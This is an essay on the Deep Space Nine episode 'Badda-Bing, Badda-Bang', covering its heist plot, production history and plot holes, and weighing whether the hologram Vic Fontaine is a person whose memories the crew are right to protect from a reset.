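# Vic Fontaine and the Deep Space Nine Episode "Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang"

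## The episode: setting, plot and making

"Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang" is the fifteenth episode of the seventh and final season of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, an American science fiction television series. It first aired in February 1999. In it, the crew of a space station rob a simulated Las Vegas casino to save Vic Fontaine, a lounge singer who is part of the simulation and knows it. Ira Steven Behr, the executive producer, wrote the script with Hans Beimler, and Mike Vejar directed.

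The series takes place in the 24th century on Deep Space Nine, a station near the planet Bajor. Captain Benjamin Sisko commands it for Starfleet, the service that explores and fights for the Federation, a league of planets that includes Earth. In the last seasons, the Federation fights the Dominion War against a hostile interstellar power, and Starfleet loses the station for a time. Sisko's second-in-command is Kira Nerys, a Bajoran. Odo, who runs security, is a shapeshifter who can take the form of objects such as furniture. Julian Bashir is the doctor, Miles O'Brien is the chief engineer, and Ezri Dax is the counselor. Worf is a Klingon, one of a warrior people. Nog, a young officer who has lost a leg in the war, is a Ferengi, one of a species of traders with very large ears and keen hearing. Kasidy Yates, a freighter captain, is Sisko's girlfriend.

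Quark, another Ferengi, runs the station's bar and rents out its holosuites, rooms that run holographic settings (called holodecks on starships). A hologram in Star Trek is a computer-run figure of light and force fields that people can touch and talk to. Bashir owns a holosuite program of Las Vegas in 1962, made by his friend Felix, and Vic sings in its hotel lounge. Vic is self-aware in the narrow sense that he knows he is a hologram, and by this point in the series several of the crew owe him a favor.

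### The rules of the program

In Tracy Hemenover's scene-by-scene synopsis, O'Brien and Bashir invite Vic into another of their programs, a re-creation of the Alamo. He turns them down and sings them a song about it instead. During the song, the lounge flickers and becomes a smoky dive, and a chorus line crowds him off the stage. A gangster named Frankie Eyes announces that he has bought the hotel and that Vic is finished there. Vic and Frankie grew up together, and according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, Frankie never forgave Vic for beating him at stickball.

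O'Brien orders the computer to delete Frankie and his enforcer, Tony Cicci, and then tries to freeze the program, but neither command works. Bashir talks to Felix and learns that Felix hid a "jack-in-the-box" in the program, a surprise plot meant to keep things interesting. The episode's plot depends on the rules that come with it.

- No command from outside will delete the gangsters or pause the story.
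- The crew can force a reset, which restarts the program from its original state, but a reset would erase Vic's memory of everyone he has met.
- If someone in the story kills Vic, the program loses him for good.
- The crew may remove Frankie only by means that fit 1962. O'Brien's example is that they could shoot him with a .45 automatic but not with a phaser, Star Trek's ray gun.
- Once Frankie is gone by fair means, the lounge goes back to what it was, as Michelle Erica Green (2004), in *Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang*, explains.

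If the crew killed Frankie with the .45, the mob would take revenge on Vic, because Frankie is a made man, a full member of the Mafia. Phaser rifles are against the game's rules, and using them would bring the same revenge. Adam Pranica, a host of the podcast The Greatest Generation (2021), therefore isn't quite right when he remarks that the crew could fetch phaser rifles and shoot Frankie in the head whenever they liked, and that they simply agree to play by the rules. But he and his co-host Ben Harrison are right that only Vic is in danger, since the crew can leave the room at any time and he can't.

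The story continues between visits. When Bashir and O'Brien next return, Cicci has beaten Vic up and his suite is a wreck. Bashir suggests that Vic take a vacation, and Vic asks whether they took one when the Dominion seized the station.

### The heist

Kira and Odo go in first to look for a weak spot. Kira is playing blackjack badly when Frankie comes over and has the dealer replace her cards until she reaches 21. Odo wins over Cicci with a small shapeshifting trick at the bar and says he is from Bajor, which Cicci takes to be in New Jersey. Between them, they learn that an old mob boss, Carl Zeemo, paid for the hotel, and that in return Frankie owes him a share of the casino's earnings, the "skim." Zeemo is coming in six days to collect the first payment.

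If Zeemo opens the safe and finds it empty, he will conclude that Frankie has robbed him. This gets around both rules. A mob boss getting rid of a thieving underling fits the 1962 setting, and the mob has no reason to go after Vic if it removes Frankie itself.

The money, about a million dollars, is kept in a countroom with a guard at the door day and night and two countmen inside. The crew spend the next days getting into position. Frankie is so taken with Kira that he lets her watch the counting. Kasidy befriends the guard from a nearby slot machine, Odo gets Ezri a job as a waitress, and Vic talks his way back into the casino by promising Frankie some high rollers. They are one gambler short until Sisko, who has disliked the whole business, volunteers, which brings the group to nine, including Vic.

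The episode then shows the plan working perfectly. At 11:45 each night one countman, Al, takes a six-minute break to phone home, and the other, Howard, orders a martini. Ezri will carry it in on a tray, stopping at the poker table so that Bashir can add a few drops of ipecac, which causes vomiting. As she leaves, Kasidy will distract the guard by accusing O'Brien of stealing her chips. Howard will run out to be sick. Nog, dressed as a maintenance man, will slip in and crack the safe, and Odo, disguised as the tray, will return to his usual form and then become a suitcase for the cash. Meanwhile Kira will keep Frankie at the bar, and Sisko and Vic will draw a crowd to the craps table. The fan wiki TV Tropes points out that the sequence looks at first like the robbery itself, with the characters narrating their own parts.

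On the night, almost nothing goes to plan. Someone bumps into Ezri and spills both martinis on her tray, Bashir's own and the one for the countroom. Bashir takes two more from a passing tray and doses one. In the countroom, Ezri finds a stranger in Howard's place who says he isn't thirsty. She asks if she can have the drink herself, so he swallows it out of spite. When he runs out, Nog gets in, but the safe has an auto-relock tumbler that he cannot get past in the four minutes remaining. Then Zeemo arrives a day early and wants to see the countroom immediately.

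From here the crew are only stalling. Kira tries to charm Zeemo and fails. When Al hangs up the phone, Bashir throws away a full house to intercept him and send him to the lobby, where Frankie is supposedly waiting. Nog has been at the lock for eight minutes. Vic steps into Zeemo's path, pretends to recognize the woman on his arm, and is so rude about Zeemo's age that Frankie tells Cicci to bury him. Under the rules, Vic would be gone permanently. Sisko saves him by shouting that everyone's a winner and throwing handfuls of cash in the air. Bashir throws his own winnings too, and the scramble for the money blocks Zeemo's way.

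Nog finally opens the safe. By then the guard has lost patience and sent O'Brien off with a colleague to be strip-searched. This leaves the guard free to notice two people coming out of the countroom, so Kasidy collapses weeping into his arms. Kira, who has spent several minutes keeping Frankie away from the countroom, now urges him to show it to his boss. Frankie opens the safe and finds it empty, and Zeemo's men march him out through the casino. The old lounge returns, and Vic and Sisko sing "The Best Is Yet to Come."

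### Holes in the rules

Critics noticed early that the rules suit the plot suspiciously well. Jamahl Epsicokhan, at Jammer's Reviews, lists them (no deleting, no pausing, no reset without losing Vic's memory) and adds "How convenient." The m0vie blog's review has the longest list of complaints, though its author likes the episode. He asks why Odo may change shape and Nog may crack a safe with his Ferengi ears if the solution has to fit the period.

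In Hemenover's synopsis the ban is on modern technology, as O'Brien's .45 illustrates, so it arguably does not cover Odo's body or Nog's ears. But this makes it harder to explain why the crew needs a safecracker. If Odo may use his body freely, he could pour himself through the crack of the safe door and work the lock from inside, as a commenter on Jammer's Reviews suggests.

Felix's design is odd as well. People visit Vic's to hear a singer and have a drink, but he added a plot twist to a program that had no plot. The m0vie blog compares this to wiping a player's saved games. The story also can't be paused, so it only works if nobody ever needs to switch off the holosuite. Quark does leave Vic's program running around the clock, as a favor to Nog, but Felix could not have known that when he wrote it. The hosts of The Greatest Generation were puzzled because Vic had been doing so well in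 the hotel business that they expected him to be untouchable. Harrison guesses that Felix wrote the gangster plot in advance and that it runs regardless of what has happened since, which seems the best explanation available.

Quark's absence from the team is harder to excuse. The others assume he will refuse because Vic is competition, but Quark rents out the holosuite where Vic's program runs.

The largest plot hole may be in the opening scene, where O'Brien and Bashir offer to transfer Vic's matrix, the data that make him up, into the Alamo program. If they can do that, they could presumably move him out of Las Vegas, reset the hotel without him and bring him back with his memory intact. Nobody proposes this in Hemenover's synopsis. Perhaps the jack-in-the-box locks him in once it has sprung, or his memories stay in the hotel when he travels, but the episode needed a line of dialogue to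 make this clear.

As the m0vie blog points out, most of this happens because the writers worked backward from what they wanted on screen. They wanted a robbery, so O'Brien cannot beam the money out of the safe. They wanted Sisko in it, so nobody else is available. They also wanted Vic in danger and the regular cast safe, and the program's rules roughly ensure that. The blog quotes Behr in the *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Companion* as saying that he was tired of stories in which the holosuite breaks down and threatens to kill everyone, and that "we just wanted to do a show about helping this hologram."

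### How it was made

Behr had wanted to make a caper story for years and had "never been able to pull it off," according to production notes that Halloween Jack (2016), in *Star Trek*, a rewatch thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, copied from Memory Alpha. With a simulated Las Vegas already standing on the show and the series about to end, it was now or never. His model was *Ocean's 11*, Lewis Milestone's 1960 film in which Frank Sinatra, Dean Martin, Sammy Davis Jr. and their friends take part in a Las Vegas casino robbery. (Steven Soderbergh's remake, which more people now know, came out in 2001, after the episode.)

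Vic himself had taken even longer to develop. Behr was a lifelong admirer of the Rat Pack, Sinatra's circle, and during the fourth season he thought of adding a singer of that type who would give romantic advice. He wanted Frank Sinatra Jr., who was a Star Trek fan and so preferred to play an alien. In the fifth season the writers tried to fit the character into "A Simple Investigation" and hoped to cast the singer Steve Lawrence, but Lawrence was busy and the scene ran too long. Behr finally found a use for the character in the sixth season, as matchmaker for Odo and Kira in "His Way." Britt's *How James Darren's Vic Fontaine Gave Deep Space Nine Its Heart* names Tom Jones and Robert Goulet as the actors the producers first sought, but that was for "His Way," about two seasons after Behr wanted Sinatra Jr.

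Behr came across the actor and singer James Darren signing autographs at a memorabilia show in North Hollywood. Darren turned the part down three times before his agent got him to read the script. He told Stobie (2021), in *Celebrating Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang with James Darren*, that he hadn't wanted to play a singer because he was one, and would have liked to be "a Ferengi or something." At the audition he hardly read from the script. He talked about where to get the right tuxedos, mentioned owning a pair of Dean Martin's shoes, and improvised lines that sounded to Behr like ones Behr had already written. When Behr wondered afterward whether they should see other actors, Beimler told him that Vic Fontaine had just been in the room.

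Casting Darren had an extra benefit for the casino episode because he had known Sinatra, Martin and Davis and had spent evenings with them at the Sands, the Las Vegas hotel where they performed. He told Stobie that filming brought back memories he had almost lost. His favorite performance on the series was the closing duet with Avery Brooks, who played Sisko. Behr had long wanted to hear Brooks sing on the show.

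The episode was expensive, though its makers don't seem to have said how much it cost. Jammer's Reviews describes it as luxurious, full of period sets and costumes, but the hosts of The Greatest Generation noticed that the number on Vic's hotel room looked like a house number nailed to foam board.

Ronald D. Moore, another of the show's writers, told the magazine *Cinefantastique* that the staff had planned this as the last stand-alone story before the long serial that closes the series, so that "The Best Is Yet to Come" would lead straight into the serial. They filmed it in that position. But the studio had spent so much on the episode that it wanted to air it during the February sweeps, one of the periods when ratings help to set the price of advertising, so it aired before "Inter Arma Enim Silent Leges," a much grimmer spy story. The m0vie blog reports Moore's account, which fits the production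 order in the MetaFilter thread.

Sources give different air dates for the episode. Epsicokhan (1999), in *Jammer's Review*, gives February 22, while TrekCore's *Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang* page gives February 24. Both can be right, because *Deep Space Nine* aired in first-run syndication, meaning the studio sold it directly to local stations rather than to a network. Each new episode had a one-week window, as Hemenover and Green record in *Star Trek*, an entry in an online episode guide, so one station could air it on Monday the 22nd and another on Wednesday the 24th.

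## What Vic knows about himself and what he can do

Frankie's takeover only matters if Vic has something to lose, which the series had established over the previous ten months, mainly in two episodes. "His Way" (April 1998) introduces Vic and has him bring Odo and Kira together. In "It's Only a Paper Moon" (December 1998), Nog moves into Vic's hotel suite after losing his leg, and Vic has to get him to leave. Viewers often call Vic self-aware or sentient because of these episodes, but that treats four different things as one: knowing that he is a hologram, remembering the people who visit him, acting on his own initiative, and having feelings. A hologram could have some of these without the others, and the evidence that Vic knows what he is and remembers his visitors is much better than the evidence that he has feelings.

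### Knowing he is a hologram

Vic brings up being a hologram himself the first time he meets the crew. He says he knows they are thinking that he "has pretty sweet pipes for a light bulb." He describes himself as photons and force fields, and says that anyone working Las Vegas in the sixties had better know the score. The m0vie blog quotes the speech and interprets it as a knowing joke from the writers, who knew that a lounge singer was a distraction from the main story and wanted to get that out of the way.

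The speech proves little by itself, since Felix could have written it into the program without Vic understanding it. The evidence is strong because Vic uses what he knows. He can tell visitors from parts of the program, he knows that other programs exist, and in "His Way" he tells a lie that depends on the difference between a real woman and a holographic copy of her. In "It's Only a Paper Moon" he uses this knowledge to argue with Nog. When Nog says he is perfectly happy here, Vic answers that there is no "here," that the place is an illusion "and so am I."

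His self-knowledge has gaps, though. Nog asks whether he dreams when he sleeps, and Vic only smiles. The m0vie blog's reviewer thinks the smile hides that Vic doesn't know.

A few weeks before the casino episode, "The Emperor's New Cloak" showed another Vic in the mirror universe, a parallel world in which many of the characters have doubles. He backs into a room with a phaser in each hand, and that world's Bashir soon kills him. According to Memory Alpha's *The Emperor's New Cloak*, this Vic is not a hologram. He appears to be human, which is odd because a character in a computer program shouldn't have a human double. Perhaps Felix modeled Vic on a real man, but the series never mentions one. A review on the m0vie blog calls the scene nonsensical but enjoyable as a joke on fans who will try to make it fit, and it is probably only a joke.

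### Remembering his visitors

Vic's memory is nearly as well established. In "His Way" he coaches Odo over several visits, and each lesson builds on the last. At the start of the seventh season, Worf keeps coming in to hear his dead wife Jadzia's favorite song and then wrecks the lounge, and Vic complains about it. In "The Siege of AR-558," in which Nog is wounded, Nog's father Rom auditions to be Vic's opening act, as Keith R.A. DeCandido (2014) recounts in his *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Rewatch* column for Tor.com. When Nog later walks into the lounge alone, Vic already knows about him because Rom is always coming in and bragging about him.

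This is good evidence because viewers have seen Rom in the lounge and can check it, and because it doesn't depend on private feelings. A reset would erase these memories.

### Acting on his own initiative

Odo has been in love with Kira for years when "His Way" begins, and he goes to Vic for advice. Vic has already noticed. He tells Odo that Kira thinks of him as a friend but likes him, so he is "halfway home," in dialogue quoted in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Deep Space Nine* (2021). Vic thinks Odo's trouble is that he is stiff and never has any fun. He puts Odo at the piano during a show and then sends him on a double date with two holographic women. Next he produces Lola, a holographic singer who looks exactly like Kira. Odo is unhappy with her because she has none of Kira's personality, and he gives up.

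Up to this point, Vic has done what Odo asked, but his next step is his own idea. He walks into a different holosuite program, where Kira is meditating, and invites her to dinner, supposedly on Odo's behalf. Then he contacts Odo and says he has turned Lola into a nearly perfect copy of Kira. Kira therefore believes Odo has asked her out, while Odo believes he is practicing on a hologram. The plan works until Kira suggests a second date outside the holosuite. Odo tells her they can't because she is a hologram, and in TrekToday's recap both of them then realize Vic has tricked them. Odo flees. The next day he and Kira argue about it and end up kissing.

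To pull this off, Vic has to keep track of two people's false beliefs at once, and he turns Odo's complaint about Lola into his cover story. He also leaves his own program without help. (This makes the plot hole about the Alamo worse, because the transfer that O'Brien and Bashir later offer him is one he has already managed by himself.)

Reviewers have criticized the trick for other reasons. Jammer's Reviews calls it a sitcom contrivance, and the m0vie blog compares Vic's lessons to those of a pick-up artist, in an episode that barely considers what Kira wants. These complaints are fair, but Vic can be pushy and still act on his own initiative.

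A stronger objection is that matchmaking is Vic's job. Behr created him for it, and in the story Felix may have too. Nobody told Vic to deceive anyone, but he may have been pursuing a goal that someone else gave him. "It's Only a Paper Moon" is the better test because in it he acts against his user's wishes.

Nog comes back to the station with an artificial leg that the doctors say is fine, though it hurts and he limps. He sleeps eighteen hours a day. The rest of the time he plays Vic's recording of "I'll Be Seeing You," the song that helped him after he was wounded, until his roommate Jake, Sisko's son, tells him to rent a holosuite. Vic performs the song for him in fifteen arrangements. Nog's medical leave lets him choose where to recover, and he chooses Vic's hotel suite.

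Vic is good for Nog at first. He gives him a lighter cane, a copy of Errol Flynn's, and throws him out of the lounge when he punches Jake. Then Nog offers to sort out the casino's accounts and finds that Vic can afford to expand. The two start planning a new casino. Nog uses the cane less and less, but he hardly speaks to his family when they visit.

Ezri, Nog's counselor, finally tells Vic she is impressed with him. She assumes that the new casino is a ploy and that Vic would never let Nog live out his life in a holosuite. Vic hastily agrees. He then tells Nog to leave, and when Nog refuses, Vic shuts off the program, leaving him in an empty holosuite with his old cane.

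DeCandido sees little initiative in this. He argues that Vic is self-aware but "can only do what he's programmed to do," so he sides with Nog because Nog called up the program, and changes course only when Ezri accidentally gives him the idea. Several of DeCandido's commenters reply that Ezri was deliberately manipulating Vic into seeing what he had to do. The reviews on the m0vie blog and Jammer's Reviews interpret the scene in much the same way, and they are probably right, since Ezri had already tried telling Vic directly that Nog should leave, and it hadn't worked.

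On either reading, the idea came from Ezri. Vic's embarrassment in front of her suggests that he hadn't planned it, though one commenter thinks he had a plan for Nog all along. DeCandido's explanation covers only half of what happens. If Vic sided by default with whoever called up the program, he would have kept siding with Nog. Instead, he throws Nog out over his protests after considering something he had overlooked. Ezri had to point it out to him, but people often need someone else to point out the obvious, and we don't doubt their free will because of it.

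Nog tries to restart the program and can't. O'Brien explains that Vic's matrix is a little different from a standard hologram's. Vic can turn himself off, and "if he doesn't want to appear he doesn't appear." Nog asks whether that means Vic has free will. O'Brien replies, "I'm an engineer, not a philosopher," as quoted in the MetaFilter thread on the episode.

The line is a joke on Dr. McCoy, the ship's doctor in the original *Star Trek*, who often made protests such as "I'm a doctor, not a bricklayer." But O'Brien's distinction is sensible. As an engineer, he can say that Vic controls his own switch, which Felix could easily have built in. Whether Vic has free will depends on what makes him use the switch, and O'Brien can't determine that from the wiring. His word "want" assumes much of the answer, but he may not mean it literally, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

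Vic stays off despite Nog's commands and comes back by himself once O'Brien has left, so something must have been running that could refuse the commands and choose when to return. Two of DeCandido's commenters infer that Vic has some awareness even while he is off. Alternatively, only the lounge and the visible Vic may have shut down while the program kept running out of sight. Nothing in the episode shows which explanation is right.

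### Having feelings

Nog's stay changes Vic as well. One evening he drops onto the couch and says he is beat, which he has never been before. Visitors usually want a song or two, or sometimes a night on the town, so until Nog came his program had never run for more than six or seven hours at a time. Now he sleeps in a bed, goes to work, reads the paper and plays cards with the boys. He tells Nog, "I've had a life," and calls it "a precious thing."

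Vic sounds like someone with feelings, but the evidence here is the weakest of the four. In his A.V. Club review, *It's Only A Paper Moon*, Zack Handlen (2014) thinks viewers are meant to see Vic's consciousness expanding. He also offers the duller explanation that the program is adjusting to Nog. Nog needs somewhere convincing to hide, so the computer gives him a more convincing Vic, who gets tired and plays cards. Handlen finds it frustrating that the series takes Vic's consciousness as a given and never explores it.

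We can't use Vic's speech about having a life to choose between these explanations, because he makes it to Nog, the person the program would be adjusting to. His slip with Ezri is more useful. He gets so caught up in the casino that he forgets Nog is there to recover, then tries to cover up the lapse. A program adjusting to Nog might well make Vic take his side, but it is harder to see what Nog would gain from Vic being embarrassed in front of Ezri.

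Vic's decision to shut down his program is even better evidence. He has just discovered that he likes being on all day, and he gives it up for Nog's sake, with no reason to expect that he will get it back. When Vic returns, Nog admits that he is scared of being hurt again, or killed. Vic tells him that if he stays in the holosuite he will die anyway, only bit by bit. Both a friend and a very well-written program would behave this way. Viewers know about Vic's feelings only from what he says and does, so no scene in the series could rule out the possibility that he is just a well-written program.

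Christopher L. Bennett, one of DeCandido's commenters, suggests that Vic may have a mind of his own and still have drives that come from being an entertainment program, much as the Doctor, the medical hologram on *Star Trek: Voyager*, is driven to heal people. This compromise fits both episodes well, and it would explain why Vic is so eager to please and was so slow to see that he was harming Nog by pleasing him.

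Nog goes back to work for a few hours a day. To thank Vic, he arranges with Quark to keep the program running all 26 hours of the station's day. When a fan asked how Nog had talked Quark into it, Ronald D. Moore, who wrote the script, guessed that Nog pays out of the same slush fund that covers O'Brien's bar tab.

### Three other kinds of hologram

Vic knows that he is a hologram and the other characters in his program don't, according to *Picard Killed Two Fan-Favorite Heroes Off-Screen?* on the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot. Fans sometimes say that he is the only hologram who knows what he is, but Professor Moriarty had already worked it out on *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1988, and the Doctor had known it since *Voyager* began in 1995.

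Moriarty, the villain of the Sherlock Holmes stories, becomes self-aware by accident when the ship's engineer asks the computer for an opponent who could defeat Data, the android officer. He takes control of the ship from inside the holodeck. In a second episode, "Ship in a Bottle," he demands to be let into the real world. No one knows how to do that, so the crew trick him into a simulation of the galaxy, which they keep running in a small memory device. Moriarty believes he has escaped. Vic knows that his own world, a hotel and its surroundings, is a simulation, and he doesn't ask to leave.

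The Doctor starts out as an emergency program that the crew switch on and off like a piece of equipment, and he spends seven years seeking recognition as more than that. In one episode he finds evidence of an operation he performed eighteen months earlier but cannot remember, and his crewmate Seven of Nine has to remind the captain that he is a sentient being with rights, as the Tor.com recap *Latent Image* (2021) describes. In another, "Author, Author," he writes a novel, and his publisher releases the first draft against his wishes on the grounds that a hologram has no rights, so the dispute goes to an arbitrator. Vic has no such dispute with anyone. Worf treats him as any hologram, in the words of the fan site Ex Astris Scientia's *Deep Space Nine (DS9) Season 7 Reviews*, and Vic complains about the damage to his lounge but doesn't claim any rights.

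The villagers of "Shadowplay," a 1994 episode of *Deep Space Nine*, do not know at first that they are holograms. Twenty-two of them have vanished, and Odo and Jadzia Dax, then the station's science officer, help look for them. A girl named Taya walks with them to the edge of the valley, where her hand disappears when she reaches past a certain point. The whole village is a projection, and the projector is failing. In DeCandido's recap, Odo and Dax tell the villagers the truth about halfway through, and they agree to let Dax switch everything off for repairs. One old man, Rurigan, remains in the empty valley. He is a flesh-and-blood refugee who re-created his home village after the Dominion conquered his world. He is ready to give it up as a fake until Odo persuades him that the villagers are as real as he is. Dax restores them, and they never learn that Rurigan is not a hologram.

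The villagers show why it helps to distinguish the four things. Before any of them knows what a hologram is, they have memories and investigate the disappearances, and Taya misses her mother. If their grief is real, a hologram can have feelings without knowing that it is a hologram. A programmer could also give that knowledge to a character who felt nothing, so having it doesn't guarantee feelings.

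Vic differs from the others because he knows what he is and is content with it. He can visit other programs, but he turns down the trip to the Alamo. His contentment has a limit, since he wants more time in his own world, though not a way out of it. Handlen sums up his case to Nog as "You should live your life because I really wish I had one." Nog's gift gives Vic more time in his world, and he celebrates by singing "I've Got the World on a String." Moore said that the writers considered having Quark exploit Vic for profit but decided against it, so nothing disturbs the arrangement until Frankie Eyes buys the hotel.

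## Why the crew will not reset Vic: the case for and against his being a person

When Frankie Eyes takes over the hotel, the crew could reset the program and get the old lounge back the same day, but with a Vic who didn't know any of them. Instead they choose a robbery that takes days to prepare and could get Vic killed for good.

Nobody in the episode explains this choice at any length. Kasidy comes closest in Hemenover's synopsis, when she tells Sisko that "You're supposed to help your friends when they're in trouble," and that Vic, hologram or not, is in trouble. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

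1. Vic has memories and friendships, and he values them.
2. A reset would destroy them and leave a singer with the same character who has never met anyone.
3. This would be a loss to Vic himself, and not only to the people who would miss him.
4. People should go to some trouble to spare a friend a serious loss.
5. So the crew should go to some trouble to avoid a reset.

The dispute over whether Vic is a person is about the third step. A person here means a being whose interests count for its own sake. If nothing can be a loss to Vic, he has no interests, so he is not a person.

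### What Vic stands to lose

Vic remembers his visitors, and the casino episode gives some evidence of what he values, because he has to choose whether to accept a reset. In a 1999 review, Epsicokhan notes that nobody wants the reset, "including Vic himself." Justin Robinson, in an essay for Fanbase Press, says that Vic rejects it immediately and that the crew never question his wishes.

He won't leave town either. "This is my life, remember?" he tells Bashir, after comparing his eviction with the Dominion's seizure of the station. O'Brien protests that it's not the same thing. "It is to me," Vic replies, in dialogue that the m0vie blog quotes. O'Brien is right about the scale, since the station fell in a war in which Nog later lost his leg. But Vic is comparing the effect on the residents, because in both cases an enemy took over the place where they lived and worked.

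The comparison explains why Vic won't leave, but not why he won't accept a reset. The crew kept their memories when they lost the station, whereas a reset would give Vic back his home but erase his memories. That would suit him if he cared only about the lounge. If he cared only about his friends, he could pack, as Frankie told him to, and see them somewhere else. He wants both, and he knowingly risks permanent deletion to keep both. If the crew fail, he tells them, "I'm the one who winds up buried in the desert." At the very least, his choices show a character with consistent preferences.

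The m0vie blog's reviewer calls the idea of a reset "horrific," especially because Vic understands it. After a reset, the singer would not have quite the same character, since he would never have stayed on long enough to get tired. It is also unclear whether he would be Vic with amnesia or a new hologram who sings like Vic. The reset would be a serious loss to Vic in the first case and would end his existence in the second.

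A more practical objection is that somebody could copy Vic's memories before the reset. In "Latent Image," a *Voyager* episode that aired a month earlier, the Doctor tells the computer to save the last 48 hours of his memory and restore it if anyone tampers with him. Someone does, and the copy works. Quark's equipment may not be capable of this. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting on DeCandido's column, guesses that Ferengi holosuites have little power and memory to spare. In Hemenover's synopsis of "Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang," nobody asks whether Vic's memories could be copied.

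### Worf's denial and the saved game

Worf doesn't think Vic can lose anything. He reminds the others that Vic "is a hologram, and therefore he does not exist." Taken literally, this is false, because Vic talks, takes up space and bruises when Cicci hits him. Worf presumably means that nobody is there to hurt, but that is the point in dispute, and he doesn't say what a hologram lacks. The missing quality can't simply be flesh and blood, since Worf served for years alongside the android Data.

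The m0vie blog's reviewer complains that Worf's attitude glosses over how Vic helped him after Jadzia's death. But Worf can be ungrateful to Vic only if Vic is a person. Worf went to the lounge to hear a song, much as other people in mourning play records, and they don't owe the record player anything.

A friendlier version of Worf's view is that the crew are protecting something they enjoy. Halloween Jack, who started the MetaFilter thread and liked the episode, calls it "basically about repairing a saved-game file." The crew have put ten months into Vic and don't want to start again. Doux Reviews says more warmly that it is human to want to keep a relationship you have built with a program. It adds that the jack-in-the-box makes sense to a salesman like Quark, because threatening that relationship brings the customers back.

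Players hate losing their progress in a game, so the crew's refusal to reset Vic doesn't by itself show that they think of him as a person. Treating the program as a game also explains why they have such a good time. Nog practices on a life-size safe in the wardroom, and Sisko rehearses with dice in his quarters.

The idea that the crew are only playing a game doesn't explain well how they talk when Vic can't hear them. In Ops, the station's command center, Nog says he owes Vic, because he thought losing his leg was the end of his career and Vic taught him otherwise. Kira says Vic changed her life and Odo's. Players can be very fond of a game, but they don't usually think they owe it a favor. Kasidy worries about Vic over dinner with Sisko, who admits he finds this a little silly. If she were only playing a part, she could have dropped it outside the holosuite. The crew also give weight to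 Vic's own refusal of the reset, which players wouldn't do with a saved game.

In *Mark Watches 'Deep Space Nine'*, Mark Oshiro concludes from the crew's behavior that they value Vic himself. He writes that they respected Vic's growth and would not let a reset undo it. He seems right about the crew, but their behavior is evidence only of what they believe, not of whether the belief is true. The saved-game reading could therefore still be right about Vic, though it is probably wrong about the crew's motives.

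Robinson is more confident. He argues that Vic is a living being by the philosophy of the Star Trek universe, because Vic is self-aware and has emotions. But the evidence for the emotions is the weakest, and the argument against the reset depends on Vic having them, or at least on what happens to him mattering to him.

The idea that friends should go to some trouble for each other is easy to accept, partly because this rescue requires so little of the crew. They are in no danger. They give up some free time in the middle of a war, which annoys Sisko, and O'Brien has an unpleasant few minutes with casino security. The episode never shows what they would sacrifice for Vic if saving him required more.

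If Vic isn't a person, the crew waste a few evenings by saving him, but if he is, resetting him would wipe out most of a friend's life. So they have a good reason for the heist even if they aren't sure about him, as long as they think it reasonably likely that he has something to lose.

### The killing of Frankie Eyes

The same caution ought to apply to Frankie, but the crew show none. O'Brien's first response is to try to delete him and Cicci, after politely asking a gangster's name, a detail the m0vie blog's reviewer enjoys. The crew later rule out killing Frankie themselves, but only because the mob would take revenge on Vic, so they plan to have Zeemo do it. Hemenover describes the officers watching "triumphantly" as Zeemo's men march Frankie off. Odo says goodbye to him with deep satisfaction, and someone passes around champagne.

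Green objected in her 2004 review that it isn't really good sport to set a man up for execution by a crime syndicate, "even if he is only a hologram." She made the point lightly and went on to praise the episode, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the crew are acting on a principle about holograms.

Vic knows that he is a hologram and Frankie, as far as anyone can tell, does not, but Frankie could still be afraid to die. The villagers in "Shadowplay" didn't know that they were holograms either, and Odo still argued that they were real.

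Frankie isn't an obvious blank, either. He holds a grudge, falls for Kira, and grows suspicious when he notices that she keeps looking at her watch and hasn't touched her drink. His boyhood with Vic never happened, but then Vic's boyhood with Frankie never happened either. Frankie even ignores O'Brien's command to delete him. When Vic ignored Nog's commands in "It's Only a Paper Moon," Nog wondered whether he had free will, but when Frankie does it, O'Brien suspects a fault in the deletion algorithm. (O'Brien is closer to the truth in Frankie's case, because Felix locked the controls and there is no sign that Frankie chose anything.)

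The crew's choice to save Vic at Frankie's expense has better defenses than Vic's self-awareness. Vic has dealt with real people for ten months, while Frankie has existed for about a week, so Vic would lose far more from a reset or deletion. This could justify saving Vic first, but not celebrating Frankie's death. Frankie has also had Vic beaten, and during the robbery he orders Cicci to kill him. People are entitled to defend a friend against someone like that. But the crew settled on their plan before that order, and they didn't look for a gentler one. A tip to the police would have fit the program's 1962 setting just as well, although the mob might have taken revenge on Vic for that too.

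O'Brien has said that Vic's matrix differs from a standard hologram's. The crew's most promising defense is that perhaps only a matrix like Vic's can support a mind. If so, Frankie has no mind and nobody has harmed him, which would excuse the crew completely. But none of them mentions this defense in Hemenover's synopsis, and O'Brien, who could presumably check, doesn't seem to.

When the old lounge returns, the casino disappears, apparently along with Frankie, the other gangsters and the staff, including Al, the countman who phones home every night. If every hologram were a person, the crew would have killed all of them. The crew obviously don't believe that, and viewers aren't supposed to either. The crew are loyal to one hologram who has been good to them, and nothing in the episode suggests they have a view about holograms in general.

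### The same question on *Voyager*

"Latent Image" treats erasing a hologram's memory as a moral question throughout. An attack on a shuttle left two young officers, Harry Kim and Ahni Jetal, equally badly hurt, and the Doctor had time to save only one. He chose Kim, and Jetal died. He broke down because he suspected he had favored Kim as a friend, which a doctor shouldn't do. Captain Janeway had his memories of Jetal and the operation erased, and the crew kept the secret for eighteen months.

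When the Doctor finds out, he accuses Janeway of violating him. She says she would do it again and compares him to a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's food, which needs repair when it breaks. Seven of Nine, who is partly machine herself, asks whether Janeway would ignore her wishes in the same way. This changes Janeway's mind. She tells the Doctor the truth, and when he breaks down again, she doesn't erase his memory. Instead, somebody sits with him day and night. Two weeks later he is no better, but he notices that Janeway is ill and sends her to sickbay.

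Janeway had a stronger reason to erase the Doctor's memory than the *Deep Space Nine* crew have to erase Vic's. The Doctor couldn't work, and the ship had no other doctor. She also erased only the memories connected with one patient, while a reset would erase all of Vic's. If she was wrong, resetting Vic against his wishes would be harder to defend, provided he is the same sort of being as the Doctor.

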